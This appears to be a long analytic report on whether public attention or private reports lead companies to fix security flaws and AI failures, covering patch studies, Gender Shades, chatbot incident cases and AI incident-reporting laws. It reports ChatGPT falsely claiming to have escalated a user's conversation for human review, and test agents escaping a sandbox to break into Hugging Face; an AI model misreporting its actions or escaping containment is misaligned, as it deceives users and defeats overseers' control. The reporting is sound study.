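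According to the blog, its model fits the data poorly, so it is a weak reason to reject the original finding. But the 29-day figure is one estimate from a period when vendors were still working out how to handle security reports, and a different model might change it a lot.

The study would be hard to repeat with current public records. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected the dated evidence for 3,758 flaws that attackers had used. They found a patch date for only 590 of them (15.7%), and none of the records showed when someone had told the vendor. Without that date, we can't work out how long a vendor took to respond to a private report.

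Excluding unreliable dates and ties, the first recorded patch came before the first recorded attack in 307 cases and after it in 59. In those 59, the median delay was 7.6 days, and only three took more than 90 days. Of the 590 patch dates, 532 came from Red Hat and Microsoft, which publish their fixes in a machine-readable format, and less organised vendors may well be slower. These flaws were also under attack, which gives vendors a reason to hurry whether or not the flaws are publicised.

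### The public list of exploited flaws

CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* requires US federal agencies to fix every flaw on the list. CISA adds a flaw only if a remedy already exists, so a listing can affect only how quickly organisations install the patch, not how quickly the vendor produces it.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares how quickly organisations fixed flaws listed in the catalog and flaws that were not, using scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Part of this gap is due to severity, because nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the rest. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted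 critical ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast as unlisted ones of the same severity. They fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not they were listed.

The medium-severity result counts against the idea that publicity alone speeds repair, since those flaws appeared on the same public list. Organisations may use the list mainly to choose among flaws that already worry them. The results for severe flaws are also ambiguous, because attackers use every listed flaw, and organisations might have hurried to fix such flaws without a list.

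Federal agencies provide a better test, since anyone can read CISA's list but only the agencies have to act on it. They were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline. When a critical flaw had a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and others 34.2%. The agencies may differ from other organisations in other ways, but a legal duty seems to make timely repair more likely than publicity alone does.

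There is also little sign that organizations rush to patch a flaw after CISA lists it. In *How quickly do we patch?*, Kopriva (2025) looked at 30 months of internet scans for listed flaws and found that the number of vulnerable systems mostly fell at a steady rate. The sudden drops had other causes, such as the retirement of old servers when Microsoft stopped supporting Exchange 2013. Kopriva calls this a quick look. The scans could detect only 200 to 250 of about 1,380 listed flaws, and CISA had listed many flaws before the 30 months began.

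#### Whether publicity takes effort from other flaws

If staff can fix only so many flaws, every flaw that publicity moves up the queue pushes another one down. The best available evidence concerns how close organisations are to that limit. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which covers the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon, organisations fully fixed 38% of the listed flaws in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 4.2 fixed flaws for a typical organisation in each year, which is what we would expect if organisations had a fixed capacity and the list kept growing.

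*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a slightly different picture, based on over a billion records that Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed to the same report. Each affected system counts as a separate case. Organisations fixed more cases in 2025 than ever before, and the typical time from detection to fix held steady at nine days. But the number of cases grew faster, so the share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%. Organisations had patched 63.7 million cases before the listing, 30% more than in 2024, but these fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. Qualys sells software that automates this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people can't keep up.

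Both sets of figures suggest that organisations have little spare capacity, which would make some displacement likely. They can't show that it happened, because they cover only flaws that ended up on the list. Showing it would require comparing how long similar unlisted flaws took to fix before and after CISA added new flaws to the list, which none of these studies did.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

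The best-known comparison for AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. All three companies' products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the share of faces whose gender each product got wrong.

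| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% | 6.6% |

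All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while Amazon's rate in August 2018 was close to IBM's and Megvii's rates in the first audit.

Each named company improved on its own earlier result, which rules out the possibility that the named companies simply had better software all along. But they might have improved without being named. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier result, so they could also have been improving, from an even worse start. With only five companies, the ranking could also be chance. If naming had no effect and the companies ranked in random order, the three named ones would take the top three places one time in ten.

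The second test used the same photographs as the first, so it can't show whether the fixes worked on other faces. A company could have raised its score by retraining its model on a wider range of faces, which would be a general fix, or by concentrating on formal portraits like those in the benchmark. Telling the two apart would require photographs that the companies had not seen. The audits also covered only one task, so they can't show whether engineers neglected other faults in the meantime.

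Even if the audit caused the improvement, publicity may not have been the reason. The auditors sent the companies the results before publication, and a private report with clear measurements might have been enough. Amazon and Kairos received neither the private report nor the bad press, so comparing them with the named companies can't separate the effects of the two.

Companies have since restricted or withdrawn several of these products. In June 2020 IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, and Amazon suspended police use of its system. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guess a person's gender and age, which removes this kind of error. The June 2020 decisions came during nationwide protests over police violence, so crediting them to the audits alone would be a mistake.

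### How companies respond to recorded incidents

Gender Shades was unusually careful publicity, with measurements that engineers could reproduce. Most AI incidents become public through news stories. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied what happened after the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, which were covered by 4,743 reports. They coded each incident by who was harmed, whether the system's developer and deployer were known, and whether these were the same organisation. In 2023, the database's editors had begun tagging reports that contained a response from the developer or deployer. The researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with a tagged report.

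Only 163 reports (3.4%) had the tag, and most of these turned out not to be what the editors had wanted. The researchers sorted them into three kinds:

- Official responses, in which the developer or deployer came forward and acknowledged the incident. There were five.
- Indirect acknowledgements, such as a quote that a journalist obtained from a spokesperson. These often blamed the user or another company.
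- Reactions from other people, including victims, parents and lawmakers.

The last two kinds make up the other 158 reports, but the researchers don't give separate totals for them. Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, was one of the five official responses. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

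The researchers conclude that a known culprit does not make a response more likely. Incidents with a single company as both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. With 48 incidents, this gap could easily be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer were three times as common among incidents with responses as in the database overall. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, but those responses came from people who could not have repaired the system. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, for instance, the database recorded 21 responses. The publicity led the state to commit to drafting a new law, but it did not change the software.

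A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. When Microsoft's AI harmed users, the company wrote a blog post, but when it harmed another organisation, the company opened an investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative, and it rests on very few cases. They also found seven incidents that drew a response after a company's product harmed its own users. In three of these, legislators had held the company to account, often under existing trade or data laws. In most of the others, the response was slight, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Legal pressure also preceded a change in Detroit, where police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. These cases fit the evidence from federal agencies, which also did more when the law required it.

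None of this measures repair directly, because a company can fix a fault without saying so or apologize publicly without fixing anything. An incident may also lack a tagged response only because nobody submitted one, as few contributors go back to look for follow-up stories. The study is good evidence that companies seldom explain themselves in public after an incident, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether publicity led to a fix.

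### The argument over early publication

Security researchers have argued for decades about how soon to publish a flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, describe one camp that favours full and immediate disclosure and another that wants limited disclosure or none. Supporters of early publication argue that vendors neglect flaws that aren't public, and that users can't protect themselves from flaws they don't know about. Opponents reply that publication also informs attackers, who can exploit the flaw before a patch exists.

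Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study that both sides could use. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş examined data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average, so keeping quiet had not kept users safe. But once the flaws became public, attacks increased by up to 100,000 times.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a vendor would take 90 days to patch a secret flaw and, using the estimate of 29 days, 61 days to patch a public one. Let a be the number of attacks per day while the flaw is secret, and suppose publication multiplies it by k. Then the number of attacks before the patch is

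secret: 90 × a  
public: 61 × k × a

Immediate publication reduces attacks only if k is less than 90/61, or about 1.5. The 90 days is an assumption, but no plausible figure would offset a large jump in attacks. Publication could still be worthwhile if users had another defence, such as turning off the faulty feature. It also does less harm when no attacker takes an interest. In another study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, only 3,164 of 75,807 published flaws had public code for exploiting them, though half of that code appeared within two days.

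This is a strong argument for deadlines like Project Zero's, because the vendor is under pressure from the first day and attackers learn of an unpatched flaw only if the vendor misses the date. The main question is then how long the deadline should be. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this choice mathematically, with the protected period affecting the quality of a patch as well as its speed. A vendor in a hurry may settle for a narrow fix, which none of the studies of patch speed would detect.

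The case for long secrecy is weaker if attackers find the flaws themselves. In Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, attackers could already exploit half of 52 well-known flaws before they became public. Attackers had successfully used all 52, so the share among all flaws must be much lower. Organisations also fixed 88% of the 52 more slowly than attackers exploited them, which suggests that quicker vendor patches would not have helped many users unless they also installed them sooner. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found a similar problem with critical flaws. The delay before disclosure had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, but the median time to remediation was still 1,668 days. Healthcare and telecommunications, which are heavily regulated, were faster.

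A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, so users have nothing to install and don't stay exposed for long after a fix. Publication is also riskier when the failure is something an attacker can use, such as a jailbreak. When a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, there is no attacker to inform, and publication warns people who might otherwise follow the advice. The security argument for secrecy therefore applies to a fairly small group of AI failures.

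## Chatbot failures reported in public and in private

Most of the evidence about how chatbot failures get fixed comes from individual cases. For five of them, public records are detailed enough to compare how the company learned of the failure and what it did next.

| Case | First known notice | Channel | Response | Did the failure return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024, soon after launch | Social media | Removals and wider changes within about two weeks of launch | Other misleading answers in 2026 |
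| Microsoft's image generator | December 2023 | Private reports, then a public letter in March 2024 | Blocked requests after the letter | Some problems never stopped |
| Grok's sexualised images | Around the start of 2026 | Public posts, then governments | Two restrictions in January 2026 | Reportedly still possible a day after the second |
| Allan Brooks and ChatGPT | 2025, after about a month of conversation | Support emails, then the press | Generic replies | Not known |
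| Wrong voting information | 2024 or earlier | Planned tests | Official voting data, some of it already planned | Found in 2024 and again in 2026 |

### Google's AI Overviews

Google opened AI Overviews to the general public in the week before 19 May 2024, a year after introducing the feature as an experiment (9to5Google, 2024). Users soon posted screenshots of absurd answers. The feature gave a serious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google published its explanation on 30 May (SiliconANGLE, *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content*, 2024).

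Google's *AI Overviews* traces the errors to several causes. Few web pages discuss eating rocks, and one of them was a satirical article that a geological software maker had republished. The feature treated the article as fact. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the feature misread an ordinary web page.

Google removed individual answers that broke its content policies, such as obscene or potentially harmful ones. It also looked for patterns in the examples and made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and relied less on forum posts that might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some types of question where they had not been helpful, and added restrictions for health questions. The rock answer fits the changes on nonsensical questions and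 satire, and the glue answer fits the change on forum posts, but Google doesn't say whether it also removed either answer by hand.

The limits on satire and forum posts come close to a general fix because they address a cause of many bad answers, whereas switching the feature off for certain questions leaves that cause in place. The feature still had problems with health after these changes, as the Guardian reported in January 2026.

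Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before screenshots of its answer spread, so the outcry was about an answer that had misled almost no one. The outcry was still useful to the engineers, because a system that can't recognise satire will probably make mistakes on more sensible questions too.

Google also said it found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This figure is a poor measure of how often the answers were wrong, because an answer can be false without breaking a policy, and a bad answer to a question that a million people asked in the same words would count only once. Google gave no accuracy rate and wrote only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature that shows an extract from a web page.

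Public reports also included fakes. Google said there were a very large number of fake screenshots, some of which appeared to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. It encouraged people to check by running the search themselves. This works while an error is still live, but once Google has removed an answer, running the search can't show whether a screenshot of it was real.

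### Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported problems with Copilot Designer first in private and then in public. Copilot Designer creates pictures from written descriptions and uses DALL-E 3, a model made by OpenAI. According to Capital Brief, Jones discovered in December 2023 that he could get past some of the protections against harmful images. He raised concerns about DALL-E 3 in January, and Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that he accused Microsoft's lawyers of blocking his attempts to warn the public.

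According to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, Jones spent three months trying to get the problems addressed. By his account, he repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and the company refused. He met Senate staff in February. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which told the Associated Press that it had received the letter but made no further comment (Fortune, 2024).

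In his letter to the commission, which he posted on LinkedIn, Jones described "systemic issues" with the tool, according to the Boston television station WHDH. His main example was the prompt "car accident", to which the tool sometimes responded with unrequested sexual content. The example was easy to understand and test, and Microsoft could not blame it on a user trying to misuse the product.

After the letter became public, Microsoft blocked some specific requests. The Decoder (2024) reported in an update to its 7 March article that the tool refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. It also displayed a warning that repeated violations would lead to a block. But it still produced images of violent car crashes and of Disney characters, despite their copyright.

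Blocking requests is a narrow fix, and it works poorly for Jones's main example. If harmless words can produce a harmful picture, the company would have to refuse those words too. The alternatives are to check the finished pictures better or to change the model, which in this case belonged to another company.

The sequence is weaker evidence than it seems that the private reports were useless and the public letter effective. A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company constantly monitors and adjusts its filters, so it may have made changes over the winter that nobody outside the company noticed. Google had also suspended the image generator in its Gemini chatbot a few weeks before the letter, and journalists were already interested in such tools, so publicity may have mattered more than usual then.

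Even so, Jones was about as well placed as anyone can be to report a failure privately. He worked for the company, understood the technology and had a prompt that colleagues could try in seconds. If his reports did stall, it was probably not for lack of detail.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use through an account on his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, X users began asking it to edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them look naked or sexually suggestive. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of these images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

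On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images, which had been free up to a daily limit. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) points out that the separate Grok app still made images for people who didn't pay. TechSpot suggested that X wanted to get the images out of its public feed quickly, and presumed that subscribers would behave better because X had their names and card details. Critics, including victims and lawmakers, called the change insulting and ineffective.

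X announced a stronger restriction five days later. Its safety team, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also began to block some kinds of image generation based on the user's location. But the next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still make such edits.

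Neither step looks like a general fix. The first limited who could use the feature on X, and the second blocked a type of edit. The model could presumably still produce the images.

The first restriction could also have made the failure harder to measure. Researchers could count the images Grok posted on X, but not those made in the Grok app, which did not share them publicly. If users had moved from X to the app, the researchers' count would have fallen even if people were making as many images as before. A developer that responds to a public count has a reason to prefer fixes that lower that count.

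This case also shows that public attention doesn't always go to rare failures. The images were both shocking and very common. Like the girls in Almendralejo, the people in them may never have used the product, so complaining in public was an obvious way to be heard.

It is unclear how much of the response was due to publicity itself. The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reports that before the second restriction, California's attorney general had opened an investigation into xAI and several countries had taken their own measures. TechSpot adds that Britain was considering a ban on X. The paywall came after weeks of outrage, and the stronger restriction came after governments had started to act. This order fits the earlier evidence that companies and agencies do more under legal pressure, although the outrage also prompted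 the governments to act.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, over nearly a month of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened when Brooks tried to report this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission, and they run to more than a million words.

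Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

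ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether an automatic system has flagged one.

A less sceptical user would have stopped there, assuming the company knew. The developer would then have received no report, even though the person harmed had noticed the failure, identified its cause and tried to report it. According to Adler, another distressed user, who died in April 2025, believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Nobody knows how many reports have been lost this way, because the people who made them think the company received them.

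Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might not escape as he had. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support replied that chatbots can make things up and suggested that he click the thumbs-down button under bad answers. Brooks wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but again got no response to the details. After several emails, he had no sign that his reports had reached anyone who could change the product.

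Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and mostly lack the training to help someone in crisis. The transcript was also hard to review, since reading a million words at 250 words a minute takes about 67 hours. But staff didn't need to read it all to see that Brooks hadn't asked about memory settings. The failure was in triage, because the first email already described the harm clearly.

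The thumbs-down button would not have helped much either, because it applies to one answer and the harm in this case built up over weeks. Someone who saw only one overenthusiastic message might reasonably think it was a minor fault of tone.

Adler read the transcripts after Kashmir Hill, who profiled Brooks in the New York Times, put them in touch. He ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers over the conversation, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. A company could therefore have found signs of trouble without receiving a complaint or asking anyone to read a million words.

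This is good evidence that the classifiers could recognise a severe case, but Adler already knew how the conversation had ended when he ran them. To judge whether they would work as an alarm, we would also need to know how often they flag harmless conversations. If they flagged one harmless conversation in 100, a service with a million daily conversations would produce up to 10,000 false alarms a day, and the staff who sorted them would face the same problem as the support team.

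It is also unclear what OpenAI fixed as a result. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which gave fewer bad answers in the company's tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those answers are a related but different failure from the one Brooks reported, and there is no good reason to think his emails led to the release.

### Wrong answers about voting

A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may never complain, because the answer looks just like a correct one. The voter may discover the mistake only at the polling station, or never. Planned tests can find such errors without relying on voters to notice them.

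Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people commonly search for. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

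In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Gardner reports wrong or outdated facts in about a third of Claude's voting answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

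These error rates don't show which system misled the most voters, because that also depends on how many voters used each one. If ten times as many people asked ChatGPT about voting as asked Claude, ChatGPT would give about three times as many wrong answers, despite its much lower error rate.

ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, ran a separate test in September. Its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 6% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and a further 16% were incomplete or unclear. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. The two tests found similar error rates, around 12% to 14%, but this is partly luck because they used different questions and didn't cover exactly the same chatbots. Both still suggest that the errors were common.

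#### How the companies responded

NPR reported the companies' replies to the seven-chatbot test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the ordinary website. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the website.

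Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a test through the developer interface would miss the banner on Claude's website that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. But the banner only gives voters somewhere to check and doesn't correct a wrong answer. If the website results were indeed comparable, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate.

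Anthropic had also tested Claude before the election. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the midterms. The company concluded that users were consistently directed to current information. But this test measured whether the models searched, and a model can search and still find an old page or misread a new one. In another test, the same models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election requests, half harmful and half legitimate. That test measured whether the models followed Anthropic's usage policy, so a model could get a perfect score and still give the wrong deadline.

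The October results may also come from newer models or from questions that Anthropic didn't ask. Still, a developer that tracked only its own two measures would have had little reason to suspect that one in three answers about voting was wrong or outdated. Like bounties, which attract reports only of the flaws they cover, testing finds only the failures that somebody has chosen to measure.

OpenAI had started working on a fix before the nonprofit published its results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) first announced a plan to use official voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote. By 20 October, ChatGPT was using this source to give users deadlines, polling locations and registration rules, with links to official pages. The nonprofit announced its findings on 26 October. If the feature had launched a week later, it would have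 looked like a response to the test.

Google made similar plans to show official data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments in Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, according to Richardson in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Supplying a current, official source is closer to a general fix than correcting answers one at a time because it addresses the outdated information behind many of the errors, but it doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use the source correctly.

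#### The same failure two years earlier

Similar failures had been reported before 2026. In early 2024, election officials and other experts tested five AI models on voting questions and rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta's Llama 2 generated an answer telling Californians they could vote by text message, which no US state allows. PBS reported that four of the five models generated answers wrongly stating that Nevada voters could not register in the final weeks before an election, although the state has had same-day registration since 2019. Meta called the test "meaningless" because it had used developer interfaces, and Anthropic raised much the same objection two years later.

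Anthropic had also found this kind of error through its own testing, without needing a public complaint. Outside experts asked an earlier version of Claude about registration and voting requirements, and it sometimes gave incorrect or outdated answers.

Error rates seem to have fallen since then, from about half in 2024 to 13.9% in 2026, but the questions, models and scoring all differed, so the figures can't be used to measure how much the chatbots improved. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that accuracy was improving, although answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. Planned testing gave companies clearer evidence than a few viral screenshots would have, but the failure persisted two years later.

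### What public attention favours

The failures that spread quickly in public were easy to show to others. People could understand the glue answer or an edited photograph from a single screenshot. They could also try the same search or prompt themselves, which made the story more convincing and easier for journalists to confirm. The products also belonged to Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk, so editors didn't need to explain why readers should care.

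These features occur together in all three cases, so it is difficult to say which matters most. The Microsoft case suggests that an easily demonstrated fault isn't enough by itself. Jones's prompt was just as short in January as in March, but the visible response came only after his letter was public.

Brooks's case shows the limits of this pattern. It embarrassed a well-known company and eventually reached a national newspaper, but no screenshot could convey a month of conversation. Other people could not easily reproduce it either, because ChatGPT's answers depended on what he and the chatbot had already written. Publicizing the case required a reporter willing to work through a long story and a victim willing to share private transcripts. Many people with similar experiences probably have neither the time nor the wish to share theirs.

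The public tends to overlook failures that look normal, such as a wrong deadline or a missing answer. In the nonprofit's test, the systems gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers linked to a page in Spanish. A person who gets one refusal has little reason to post about it and can't tell that English speakers get fewer. Finding that difference requires asking the same questions in both languages and counting the results.

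#### When publicity leads to a general fix

Of the three failures that drew a quick public outcry, only the one involving AI Overviews led to changes that clearly went beyond the reported examples. Google had received many different examples at once, which helped its engineers identify shared causes. Google could also change which web pages the feature used without retraining a model. Public complaints also led OpenAI to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it could do because it had an earlier version to restore.

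Microsoft and X had no equally easy fix. Microsoft relied on another company's model, and X would have had to remove an ability that the model also used for harmless edits. The type of fix may therefore depend more on how the product works than on how angry the public is. An outcry can make a fix more urgent without making it easier, so a company that needs to be seen to act within days will tend to choose a fix it can finish in that time.

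#### What the cases leave out

All five cases are known because somebody publicised them, so they are a poor guide to how well private reporting works. Suppose 100 people each report a fault privately, and the company fixes 90 of the faults. Five of the ten people it ignored then go to the press. An outsider would know of only five private reports, all failed, and would conclude that the channel was useless when it had worked 90% of the time. Jones and Brooks both went public after their private reports brought no result, so their cases can show that private reports sometimes fail but not how often.

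The cases can also make publicity seem more effective than it was. Google, for example, may have been preparing some of its dozen changes before anyone asked about eating rocks. To establish what an outcry changed, researchers would need dated internal records showing when staff first learned of a fault, when they began work on it and what they postponed to do so. OpenAI published part of such a history for its models' habit of mentioning goblins, but that habit was harmless, and companies have much less reason to be open about a failure that might lead to a lawsuit.

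## What companies disclose and what the law makes them report

The law requires some AI companies to report certain failures. This could correct part of the bias in news coverage and bounties, because companies must report the harms the law lists even if no journalist would write about them and no bounty would pay for them. But the lists are short and mostly cover disasters. In May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had such laws for AI, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

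### What the laws cover

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which are failures that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 covers systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

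California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths and injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophe, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar events.

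| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Common harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the organisations that use them | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | Harms from most ordinary chatbots |
| EU, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Wrong answers and bad advice without serious harm |
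| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Bad advice, discrimination, deepfakes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | A new state office | Much the same as in California |

None of these laws would normally require a report about a chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline, however many voters it misleads. Allan Brooks's case is harder to classify. In the EU, severe psychological harm might count as serious harm to health, provided OpenAI accepted that ChatGPT had probably caused it. California probably wouldn't require a report, because nobody had lost control of the model and one person's distress wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

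In the EU, the maker of the credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes might have to report it, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights. But the maker would have to discover the pattern first, since the reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A duty to report therefore helps much more with disclosure than with detection. The EU also requires companies to monitor their systems after release, but *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that the rules don't specify how to analyse the data.

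### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, in order to measure their skill accurately.

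Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The public therefore learned of the failure from the victim. If the agents had broken into a small company with poor security logs, that company might never have made an announcement for OpenAI to respond to.

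California's reporting system played no part. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, as the think tank GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. The difference may be due to the EU's voluntary code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, whether or not anyone is injured.

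OpenAI then quarantined the research model involved in the incident and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. These steps limit the danger while engineers look for a fix, but they don't show that anyone has found one.

The outside investigation could not settle this either. Mission Local reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May, well before that period. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so outsiders learned in detail what the agents did but very little about the repair.

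OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents, covering six runs, in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had known.

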